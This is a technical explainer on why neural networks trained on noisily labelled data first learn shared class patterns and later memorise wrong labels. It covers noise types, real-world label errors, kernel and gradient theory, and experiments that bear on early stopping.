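# Why models trained on noisy labels come to fit the noise, and how to detect when to stop training

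## Label noise, training curves and early stopping

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a dataset, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". When a neural network trains on such data, its accuracy on new examples often rises to a peak and then falls, because the network usually learns what most examples have in common before it fits the individual mistakes. Early stopping means ending training near that peak, or going back afterwards to a copy of the model saved there. It is simple and takes little extra computation, provided somebody can tell where the peak is.

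### Labels, loss and two kinds of accuracy

In supervised classification, a model learns from examples that each pair an input, such as an image, with a label naming one of C classes. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George et al., 2025) distinguishes the true class of an input from the class the dataset gives it. An example is mislabelled when the two differ. The noise rate, ρ, is the fraction of training examples that are mislabelled.

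For each input the model returns C numbers that sum to 1, its confidence in each class, and the class with the highest number is its prediction. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a single example with given label y, that loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_y$$

where p_y is the model's confidence in the given label, and the training loss is the average over all examples. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, works through the data in small batches and changes the weights a little after each one. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

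Because only the given label appears in the formula, a model that confidently predicts the true class can have a higher average loss than one that guesses uniformly. With ten classes, a noise rate of 0.4 and wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine classes, a model that always puts 0.99 on the true class and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 0.01 on each correctly labelled example and about 6.8 on each mislabelled one. Its average loss is 2.7, compared with 2.3 for a model that gives every class a probability of 0.1. Putting 0.6 on the true class and splitting the rest evenly lowers the average to about 1.55, and no model whose output depends only on the true class can go lower. To get from 1.55 towards zero, a model has to predict the wrong labels of individual mislabelled examples. Memorisation means fitting a particular example's given label when the shared pattern does not predict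 it. A model that fits every training label, right or wrong, has reached interpolation.

Training accuracy is the share of training examples on which the prediction matches the given label. Test accuracy, in research on this subject, is the share of separate, correctly labelled examples on which it matches the true class. At ρ = 0.4 a perfect classifier therefore scores 60% in training and 100% on the test. Write a for the share of correctly labelled training examples that the model gets right, and M for the memorised fraction, the share of mislabelled ones that it predicts with their wrong label. Then

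$$\text{training accuracy} = (1-\rho)\,a + \rho M$$

A training accuracy of 60% could mean a = 1 and M = 0, which is a perfect classifier, or a = 0.8 and M = 0.3, which is a mediocre one that has already fitted a good deal of noise. Knowing which labels are wrong would be enough to tell the two apart, but nobody has that information in practice.

### Three patterns of wrong labels

Most experiments start from a clean dataset and corrupt its labels, so that the experimenters know the true classes. The most common choice is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A transition matrix describes the corruption, with entry T_ij giving the probability that an example of true class i receives label j.

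Symmetric noise draws the wrong labels evenly from the other classes. At ρ = 0.4, about 3,000 of the 5,000 training cats keep their label, and about 222 are relabeled as each of the other nine classes. Papers differ on whether the random draw can include the true class, which matters when comparing their results. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gives both conventions. If the draw includes the true class, some "corrupted" labels are correct by chance, and a nominal noise rate of 40% on ten classes is actually only 36%.

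Noise is asymmetric when some wrong labels are more likely than others. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a dog, which is more likely to be mislabeled as a cat than as a fish. In the extreme form, pair-flip noise, all the wrong labels in a class name the same other class. A common way to create it is to change each corrupted label to the next class in the list, so that 2,000 of the 5,000 cats are labeled "deer", some deer are labeled "dog", and some trucks, the last class, are labeled "airplane", the first.

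*SIGUA* (2018) points out that pair-flip noise is much harder to handle than symmetric noise at the same rate. This is because pair-flip noise gives all the mislabelled examples in a class the same wrong label, while symmetric noise spreads them across the other classes. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, 60% of cats are labelled "cat" and each wrong label accounts for about 4.4%. With 40% pair-flip noise, a single wrong label accounts for 40%, so the true label leads by 20 percentage points instead of 56. The same arithmetic sets the limits that *Self-paced Resistance Learning against Overfitting on Noisy Labels* (2021) states. With C classes, the noise rate has to stay below (C−1)/C for symmetric noise, which is 90% with ten classes, and below 50% for pair-flip noise. Beyond those limits, the true label is no longer the most common one in its class.

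In instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the example itself. A truck that looks like a car at 32 by 32 pixels is more likely to be labeled "automobile" than a truck in plain side view. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in human mistakes. The researchers collected three labels for each CIFAR-10 training image through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Single workers' labels were wrong 17 to 18% of the time. A majority vote lowered the noise rate to 9%, while choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one raised it to 40%. The researchers then sorted the images of each true class into five clusters by visual similarity. The errors differed between clusters of the same class, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the noise depends only on the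 class (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶).

An ordinary network reached 77.7% test accuracy when trained on the human labels with 40% noise, and 9 points more on synthetic noise with the same average transition matrix. A method that does well on synthetic noise therefore still needs to be tested on human labels.

### Where wrong labels come from

Crowd workers are only one source of label noise. ImageNet, a photograph collection used in much of computer vision, drew its images from web searches. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) note that an image's label typically comes from the search query that retrieved it. They re-examined the 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the labels were incorrect. A third of the images show objects from more than one class.

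RVL-CDIP, a standard benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, comes from documents that tobacco companies had to release in litigation. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) put its error rate at 10.5%, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. Of the letters that they could relabel, 84% were memos, which is close to naturally occurring pair-flip noise. The definitions above do not cover all of the errors they found. About half are pages that fit none of the 16 categories, and others fit two or more. Only 3.8% of the collection has a wrong label and a single right one to replace it.

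Automatic labelling is cheaper still. Chibane and colleagues describe hand-written rules, such as one that marks any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive. The noise rate in their benchmark's 19 rule-labelled datasets ranges from 3% to 50%. Language models now label data too, with uneven results. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) tests how well they find and classify names in text. It reports F1 scores of 60.7 to 70.8 out of 100 for three sets of model-made labels on the OntoNotes corpus. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort research papers by field. It labelled 64.7% of the database papers correctly overall, but 81.0% in one cluster of similar papers and 21.6% in another. This variation within a single class is another example of instance-dependent noise.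 GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so the accuracy figures may well be out of date.

### Networks can fit labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that networks can fit wrong labels even when no pattern connects them to the images. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a random one and trained standard networks without retuning any settings. The random labels stayed fixed from epoch to epoch, so a network could fit them only by memorizing each image's label. The table gives accuracies in per cent for runs without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout, which are commonly used to reduce overfitting.

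| Network and dataset | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three-hidden-layer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Networks trained on random labels can only reach chance accuracy on the test set, which is 10% with ten classes and 0.1% with a thousand, but their training accuracy is almost as high as with true labels. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. Weight decay and dropout did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. With both, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of its random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed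 to converge on randomly labelled CIFAR-10.

A theorem in the same paper helps explain this result by showing that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours as in these experiments, that is about 102,000 weights. The CIFAR-10 networks in the table each have more than 1.3 million.

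The finding left learning theory with the puzzle of why these networks generalise from clean data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks were in effect simple models, their training error would have to be close to their true error. Random labels force a high true error, so they would also force a high training error. But the networks can fit random labels, and they still generalise well from real ones. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) credits the experiment with starting a large research effort, but judges that this work had not produced a satisfactory explanation.

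Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only part of the CIFAR-10 labels, which is the case most relevant to people with noisy data. At every level of corruption, from none to all, the networks fitted the training set perfectly. Test error after training rose steadily with the amount of corruption, up to the 90% expected from random guessing. So a network trained with a tenth or a third of its labels wrong has ample capacity to memorise them all, and ordinary training will lead it to do so if it runs for long enough. The choice of how long to train therefore affects accuracy.

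### Choosing one checkpoint from a run

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. A run of 100 epochs that saves one after each epoch produces 100 checkpoints, and early stopping means choosing one of them. The choice matters because test error often falls at first and later rises when a model is trained on noisy data (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025, *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*). The epoch at which accuracy on clean test data peaks is called the turning point, and early stopping aims to keep the checkpoint from that epoch.

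The gain from early stopping depends on the data. When Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with its original labels and weight decay as the only regulariser, the best checkpoint scored 72.6% and the last one 67.2%. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, they saw no potential benefit from stopping early. They called the ImageNet gain "potential" because they had used the test set to find the best checkpoint, and a test set that has helped to choose a model no longer gives an unbiased measure of it.

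The standard remedy is a validation set, which is kept separate from the training and test sets. One measures accuracy on it after each epoch and, at the end, keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) also supports this practice with theory. If the validation labels are clean, the method works without knowing the rate or type of noise. Memorising a wrong training label does not improve accuracy on correctly labelled examples outside the training set, so validation accuracy rises and falls with test accuracy. Validation accuracy is still subject to sampling error. For a model that is 80% accurate, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 validation examples and 0.6 with 5,000. Because the curve fluctuates, practical rules stop training only after several checks without improvement, and the number of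 checks is called the patience.

Clean labels are hard to get, and if they weren't, the training set would probably have them too. Larson and Leach needed seven annotators and about two years to check RVL-CDIP, and they first had to define each category because nobody had published criteria. A validation set can be far smaller than RVL-CDIP's 400,000 pages, and for cats and trucks a few thousand careful labels are practical. But checking only a sample can miss errors. An earlier review of 16,000 pages by the same group somewhat underestimated the error rate, perhaps because some kinds of error become visible only across many documents. Volkov and colleagues had to revise their class definitions repeatedly while relabelling ImageNet, as new borderline cases came up. Medical labels need specialists, who often disagree with one another, as Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) stress in *Benchmarking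 Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*.

Software that detects label errors is at best a partial substitute. The common tools flag examples whose given label is assigned a low probability by a trained model. Larson and Leach explain that this fails on their data because, where the errors are frequent and all go in the same direction, the model learns the wrong convention and predicts it with high confidence.

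The other way to get a validation set is to split it off from the training data, which leaves its labels as noisy as the rest and takes examples away from training. Yuan and colleagues measured the combined effect on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. Holding out 5% of the training data gave a final test accuracy of 80.3%, and holding out 30% gave 77.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and fewer examples of each, accuracy fell from 49.7% to 43.7%. Their measurements also confirm that a larger validation set makes checkpoint selection more precise, so the drop in accuracy must come from the missing training examples. Validation-free rules avoid this drop by holding out no examples, but they have to find the turning point from a model's behaviour on the same partly wrong labels that it is learning to fit.

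## Why the shared pattern is learned before the wrong labels

Stopping early can help only if a network learns the classes before it fits the wrong labels. Researchers first saw this order in experiments and later derived it for simplified models. The derivation is shortest for squared loss, where the training error splits into independent parts that each decay at their own rate.

### Real labels and random labels

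Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can fit random labels, but left open whether they also memorise real data one example at a time. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They reasoned that if networks memorised each example separately, all examples should be about equally easy to learn. They trained a network for a single epoch from 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real labels, it consistently got many examples right and others wrong. With random labels, the differences between examples were much smaller but still larger than chance alone would produce, so even there the network made some use of shared patterns.

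Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training set. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. The boundaries between predicted classes became more intricate at the same stage. The researchers measured this intricacy by the share of images whose predicted class can be flipped by changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. That share increased greatly as the network went from learning real patterns to fitting noise.

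Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. It made networks slower to fit random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones, but it does not reliably prevent memorisation.

Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first. *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin, 2023) points out that their experiments did not explain why or how this happens.

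### A separate speed for each direction

Take n training examples and write the given labels as a vector y, with +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Let u(t) be the vector of the model's outputs on those examples at time t. Training minimises the squared loss ½‖y − u‖² by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which t corresponds to the step size times the number of steps. The outputs then follow

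$$\frac{du}{dt} = H\,(y-u)$$

The n × n matrix H is the kernel. Its entry H_ij measures how much a step that corrects the output on example j also changes the output on example i. This entry is large for two similar photographs of ships and close to zero for two unrelated images. The derivation assumes that H stays fixed during training, which is exactly true of a linear model and approximately true of an extremely wide network.

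H is symmetric, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors v_1, …, v_n with eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_n. Each eigenvector is a pattern of outputs across the whole training set that H rescales without changing its shape. Write c_k for the part of the error y − u that lies along v_k. Multiplying the equation above by v_k gives

$$\frac{dc_k}{dt} = -\lambda_k c_k, \qquad c_k(t) = c_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t}$$

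The model therefore learns each direction at its own speed, independently of the others. If its outputs start near zero, then by time t it has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−λ_k t) of the labels' component along v_k.

What remains is to see which patterns have large eigenvalues. For an eigenvector of length one,

$$\lambda_k = \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,v_{k,i}\,v_{k,j}$$

This sum is large when v_k gives the same sign to examples that are similar to each other. A pattern such as "ships positive, trucks negative" mostly does this, since most ships resemble other ships more than trucks. A pattern that gives opposite signs to near-identical ships has a small eigenvalue, because its terms cancel. So true labels lie mostly along directions with large λ. Random errors are spread equally, on average, across all n directions, nearly all of which have small λ.

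Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for wide two-layer networks trained in ordinary discrete steps. With step size η, the training loss after k steps is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\big\|(I-\eta H)^k\,y\big\|^2$$

They then computed the eigenvectors of H for pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR. The true labels aligned much more with the top eigenvectors than random labels did, and the network fitted the true labels faster. Labels chosen to match the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue took the longest to fit. This explains why Zhang and colleagues had found that networks fit random labels more slowly.

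*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) measures how uneven the learning speeds are in a realistic network. The paper computes the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every weight, for a network with about 270,000 weights on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. Only 10 to 20 of the Jacobian's singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest one. The eigenvalues of H are the squares of these singular values, so if the kernel stayed fixed, the network would learn all but 10 to 20 of the 10,000 directions at no more than a hundredth of the top speed.

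The weak point of the derivation is its assumption that the kernel stays fixed. The convergence theorem that Arora and colleagues build on requires a hidden layer whose width grows with n⁶, where n is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, that is 10²⁴ neurons before constant factors. Practical networks are far narrower, and their kernels can change as they learn new features. However, Li and colleagues found fairly similar distributions of singular values before and after training, which is some evidence that the split between fast and slow directions persists.

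### A worked example

Suppose that a fifth of the labels are wrong (ρ = 0.2), equally in both classes, and write y* for the vector of true labels. Let all examples of a class be equally similar to one another, and let every example also have something that it shares with no other. A kernel with these properties is

$$H_{ij} = \frac{0.95}{n}\,y^*_i y^*_j + 0.05\,\mathbf{1}[i=j]$$

The last term is nonzero only when i and j are the same example. The shared direction, y*, has eigenvalue 0.95 + 0.05 = 1, and every direction perpendicular to it has eigenvalue 0.05.

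The given labels split into two parts, y = 0.6 y* + e. The wrong labels reduce the shared component from 1 to 1 − 2ρ = 0.6 and add a remainder e perpendicular to it. With the true class taken as positive, e is −1.6 on each mislabelled example and +0.4 on each correctly labelled one. The table shows both parts over time. An output above zero means that the model predicts the true class.

| Time t | Shared part fitted | Noise part fitted | Output on correctly labelled examples | Output on mislabelled examples |
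|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 95% | 14% | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 100% | 39% | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| 40 | 100% | 86% | 0.95 | −0.78 |

At t = 3 the model predicts the true class of every example, including those whose labels are wrong. It has already fitted 14% of the noise, which lowers its outputs on the mislabelled examples but does not yet change their sign. The sign changes at about t = 9.4, when the memorised fraction M goes from 0 to 1. By t = 40 the model confidently predicts the wrong labels.

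With ρ = 0.4 and the same two speeds, the sign would change at about t = 3.5, because the shared component would be only 0.2 and less fitted noise would outweigh it. A higher noise rate therefore leaves less time between learning the classes and memorising the errors. With real kernels, M rises gradually because they have many different eigenvalues and some mislabelled examples are easier to isolate than others.

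The argument depends on the errors being random. In pair-flip noise, the model can learn early on how often cats are labeled "deer", which doesn't change its predictions as long as "cat" is the more common label. It learns slowly which particular cats are mislabeled, because that is random. Instance-dependent noise can break the assumption of randomness. If human annotators give the same wrong label to a cluster of similar images, the error is itself a shared pattern with a fairly large eigenvalue. According to the derivation, the model will then fit the error early, perhaps along with the correct labels of less common kinds of image.

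### The same process in gradients

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, for which the errors don't decay as simple exponentials. The gradients of individual examples lead to the same order, though. With two classes labelled 0 and 1, let p be the model's confidence in class 1 and h its raw output before conversion to a probability. The gradient of the loss on an example x with given label y is

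$$(p - y)\,\nabla h(x)$$

The factor ∇h(x), the derivative of the raw output with respect to the weights, depends on the image and not on its label. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin proved for infinitely wide two-layer networks that similar inputs have similar ∇h at the start of training. Measurements on networks with up to five layers of 512 neurons showed the same relation. The label affects only the other factor, p − y. At the start of training p is about 0.5, so p − y is about −0.5 for a correctly labeled example of class 1 and about +0.5 for a mislabeled one. Two similar images with different labels therefore push the weights in nearly opposite directions.

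With ρ = 0.2, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones by 80 to 20, so the summed gradient points in almost the same direction as it would with clean labels but is about 60% as long. As Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin put it, the mislabelled examples only make the step smaller at this stage. Each step lowers the loss on nearly all correctly labelled examples and raises it on nearly all mislabelled ones.

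This balance changes as the model learns. When its confidence in the true class reaches 0.8, the factor has fallen to 0.2 for a correctly labelled example and risen to 0.8 for a mislabelled one. The 80% of examples with correct labels and the 20% with wrong labels now have equal totals (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), so they cancel out along the shared direction. The remaining parts of the gradients are specific to individual examples, so from then on the model can lower its loss only by memorising them, and each mislabelled example has four times the weight of a correctly labelled one.

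Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin also tracked the gradients in deep networks on several classification problems. The correctly labelled examples dominated at first, but less so as training went on. Around the point where test error was lowest, the mislabelled examples began to contribute noticeably to the updates.

### Proofs that the correct labels come first

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that this order can arise without a deep network, in a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. The inputs come from two Gaussian clouds in p dimensions, centred at +v and −v for a unit vector v. The best classifier predicts the class from the sign of the input's component along v. Up to some time T, the training updates correlate well with v, and at T the classifier predicts the true class of mislabelled examples more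 accurately than at the start. Meanwhile, the factors that scale each example's contribution to the gradient shrink for correctly labelled examples and grow for mislabelled ones. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises all the wrong labels.

The theorem holds in the limit of many examples and many dimensions, with p between (1 − ρ)n and n and a small enough spread in each dimension. Each cloud is still very wide compared with the distance between the centres, because the small spreads add up over thousands of dimensions. The extra dimensions make memorisation possible. Once the classifier has found v, its updates begin to point in directions perpendicular to v, and there are enough of these directions to single out every mislabelled example.

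Li and colleagues study a nonlinear network with one hidden layer and squared loss. Their inputs lie in K tight clusters, each containing a single true class, and at most a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster is wrong. They prove that within O(K) steps, gradient descent finds a network that predicts the true class of every input in every cluster, including the mislabelled training examples. As in the kernel derivation, this happens because members of a cluster have nearly identical rows in the Jacobian, so gradient descent can quickly move their predictions together but only slowly pull one away from the rest.

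The proof covers only low noise rates. Li and colleagues code the classes as numbers between −1 and 1 and require the noise rate ρ to be at most an eighth of the smallest gap between two of them. That limit is 25% for two classes at −1 and 1, and 2.8% for ten evenly spaced classes. The real limit can be much higher. When they randomly corrupted half of the labels in MNIST, an early-stopped network still predicted the true labels of nearly all the training images.

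A more serious objection, from Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin, is that the proof needs several correctly labelled examples at the same location as each mislabelled one, and real datasets often don't have them. The theorem does allow the examples in such a cluster to differ, but only by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/K². Photographs of ships vary far more than that. The theorem is best understood as a proof that the mechanism works when the shared pattern is very strong, and it can't be used to predict what happens on a particular image collection.

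*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* drops the requirement of tight clusters and instead gives each example a large individual part. Each input has two patches, one containing a fixed signal vector μ multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the true class, and the other containing random noise independent of the class. The network is a two-layer convolutional network with fixed output weights. The theory describes its learned weights using one coefficient for the signal and one for each training example's noise patch, so it can track learning and memorisation separately.

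The proof shows that at some time T₁ the signal coefficients exceed all the noise coefficients. At that point the network predicts the true class of every training example, even the mislabelled ones. Its test error is at most exp(−d/(C′n)), where d is the number of values in a patch and C′ is a constant. This bound is tiny because the theorem requires d to be at least of order n². The loss also separates the correctly labelled examples, where it is at most log 2 (about 0.69), from the mislabelled ones, where it is at least log 2. *Detecting Noisy Labels Using Early Stopped Models* (Hergert and Jelasity, 2024) applies a related idea in practice, using the predictions of several checkpoints from around the stopping point to flag labels that are probably wrong.

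The two stages depend especially on the theorem's condition that n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) has a fixed order of magnitude, where σ² is the variance of each value in a noise patch. This keeps signal learning and memorisation on comparable scales, with the signal slightly ahead. The researchers tested the prediction on artificial data with n = 100, d = 2,000 and 10% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their wrong labels, fell to zero and then gradually rose. Since d is well below n² = 10,000 here, the pattern seems to extend beyond the conditions of the proof. A standard deep network trained on CIFAR-10 airplanes and automobiles with 20% flipped labels went through the same two stages.

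None of this gives a usable stopping rule, because T₁ depends on the data distribution and on details of the training dynamics that nobody knows for a real dataset.

### What the models predict for later training

A network has to give different outputs to similar inputs to fit a wrong label, and Li and colleagues proved that this requires a large change in the weights. If two inputs are within a distance ε of each other and their labels differ by δ, the weights must move a distance of at least order δ/ε from their initial values. But learning the true classes of tight clusters requires a distance that grows only with the square root of the number of clusters. This is a second explanation for the delay, and it means that keeping the weights close to their initial values could be an alternative to stopping early.

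The proofs that the later stage hurts accuracy on new data are weaker. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves that once the training loss is close to zero, test error is at least half the smaller of the two flipping probabilities. If a fifth of the labels in each class are wrong, test error is therefore at least 10%. But this bound relies on an unusual test distribution, in which each test input contains the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example, plus some fresh noise. A network that has memorised the patch of a mislabelled example will therefore give the wrong answer when that patch appears in a test input. The researchers justify this setup as a model of spurious features, such as backgrounds that recur in training and test images. That is plausible for some datasets, but much of the harm follows directly from the assumption that test inputs reuse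 training noise.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study regression, where the targets are numbers and random errors in them take the place of wrong labels. The target depends on a single hidden direction in the input. A network with m neurons and small initial output weights first learns this direction, in a time that does not grow with m, while training error and test error (measured on inputs not used in training) fall together. To fit the random errors as well, its output weights must become about √m times larger, and they grow slowly, so overfitting begins only after a time proportional to m. The network then also loses the hidden direction it had learned, and test error rises. Montanari and Urbani call this loss "feature unlearning".

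According to this theory, wider networks overfit later if the ratio of training examples to weights stays constant, which means that a wider network also has more data. A network with large initial output weights partly or wholly skips the stage in which it finds the hidden direction, and it generalises poorly from the beginning.

Most of this account comes from an approximate method of statistical physics that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. Its predictions agree well with simulations of real two-layer networks. Montanari and Urbani rigorously proved only that the gap between test and training error stays small for times well below m^(1/4), and that the network closely follows the first-stage equations for a still shorter initial period. With 10,000 neurons, m^(1/4) is 10, whereas in the approximate theory overfitting begins at a time of order 10,000. Their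 proof therefore rules out immediate overfitting in a wide network but doesn't establish the later rise in test error.

A linear model shows more clearly how late fitting can hide what a model has already learned. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) studies a case where the targets contain a signal of strength θ along one direction, plus random noise. The inputs vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Gradient flow learns quickly along the strong directions and slowly along the weak ones, at rates of 1 and 0.01 in the paper's main example. The model needs large weights to fit a target along a weak direction, so by the end of training it has amplified the noise there by a factor of ten.

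At t = 5, the model has fitted 99% of what it can learn along the fast directions, and noise from the targets is still only half as large in the slow directions as in the fast ones. By t = 100, it is more than six times as large in the slow directions. Coeurdoux and colleagues study when the signal stands out from this noise as an eigenvalue of the weight matrix clearly separate from all the others. They find that a weak signal never stands out, while a strong one emerges and remains visible. A signal of intermediate strength emerges and later disappears, so it is visible only if training stops in between. This last case doesn't occur if all directions have the same speed.

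Numerical calculations support the conjecture that these three cases are the only possible ones. All three also appeared in simulations with a continuous range of speeds, where signals of strength 2 and 3 were visible only for a limited time and one of strength 10 stayed visible. However, the theory concerns the signal's visibility in the weights, and Coeurdoux and colleagues leave its exact relation to test error to future work.

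### Why a delay need not mean harm

The derivation with the fixed kernel explains why wrong labels come late. It does not show that fitting them lowers test accuracy, and in the worked example it doesn't. Take a new example that resembles the training examples of its class but shares none of their individual features. Its kernel value with training example j is (0.95/n) y*(x) y*_j, where y*(x) is its true class. Training changes the model's output on it only through the shared part of the error, and the output is

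$$f(x,t) = 0.57\,\big(1-e^{-t}\big)\,y^*(x)$$

This always has the correct sign. Between t = 3 and t = 40, the model goes from memorising none of the wrong labels to memorising all of them, but test accuracy stays at 100% because each memorised label affects only the example that carries it.

Real kernels don't separate so neatly. If a new image closely resembles a mislabelled training image, the model will tend to give it the same wrong label. The harm depends on how far each memorised label's influence extends and how many new examples fall within that range, so it can't be determined from the eigenvalues on the training set alone.

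General bounds on test error don't settle it either. Arora and colleagues proved that the test error of their fully trained network is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^{\top}H^{-1}y}{n}}$$

This formula divides each component of the labels by its eigenvalue, so components along slow directions raise its value most. For the kernel in the worked example, the value is 3.6 times as high with a fifth of the labels wrong as with clean labels, even though the memorised labels cause no test errors. An upper bound of this kind can guarantee that a model generalises, but a high value isn't evidence that the model generalises poorly. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses the same exponential solution to calculate test error directly. It finds that stopping early is best for some kernels, while for others test error keeps falling until the model has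 fitted every wrong label.

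## What loss and accuracy show when memorisation begins

In experiments with deliberately corrupted labels, researchers can record the memorised fraction M alongside the training curves and check which changes in the curves accompany memorisation.

### Why training accuracy pauses near 1 − ρ

By the identity given earlier, training accuracy equals (1 − ρ)a + ρM, where a is the network's accuracy on the correctly labelled training examples. If the network learns the shared pattern first, a climbs towards 1 while M stays close to 0, and training accuracy levels off near 1 − ρ. After that, training accuracy can rise much further only if M rises. Raising M by 10 percentage points adds 10ρ points to training accuracy, which is 2 points at a noise rate of 0.2 and 8 points at 0.8. The training accuracy curve therefore rises steeply, flattens, and rises again as the network fits the wrong labels.

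Memorisation may already have started when the curve is flat near 1 − ρ, because a fall in a can offset a rise in M.

### An experiment on handwritten digits

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, recorded all of these quantities after every epoch on MNIST. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a network in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and about 670,000 weights. The label noise was symmetric, and a corrupted label was never the true class. At each noise rate they trained ten networks for 200 epochs, each network with its own initial weights and draw of wrong labels. They used Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent, with a constant learning rate and no dropout or weight decay.

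The table gives averages over the ten runs, which is why the epochs are fractions.

| Noise rate | Training accuracy at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when M reaches 10% | Epoch when M reaches 50% | Epoch when M reaches 90% | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.790 | 0.973 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 0.855 |
| 0.4 | 0.591 | 0.965 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 0.659 |
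| 0.6 | 0.393 | 0.948 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 0.430 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.863 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 0.200 |

At epoch 5, training accuracy was within one percentage point of 1 − ρ at every noise rate ρ. M, the fraction of mislabelled images for which the network predicted the wrong label it was given, was at most 0.03. The networks predicted the true class of 94 to 96% of the mislabelled images at noise rates up to 0.6, and of 83% at 0.8. At 0.8, training accuracy matched 1 − ρ exactly, but this is partly a coincidence. If M was 0.03 there, mislabelled images contributed 2.4 of the 20 percentage points, and a, the accuracy on correctly labelled images, was only 0.88.

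Test accuracy then fell, by 31 points at ρ = 0.4. With clean labels, it peaked around epoch 109 and ended within 0.1 points of its best, so long training alone did not cause the drop. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* includes a similar control on artificial data, in which no labels were flipped and the network's signal coefficients stayed above its noise coefficients throughout training.

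The final test accuracies are fairly close to 1 − ρ. A classifier that copied the given label of the most similar training image would also score about 1 − ρ if the most similar image nearly always showed the same digit. The memorised labels on MNIST evidently affected many new images, unlike in the worked example with the fixed kernel, where a memorised label affected only the example that carried it.

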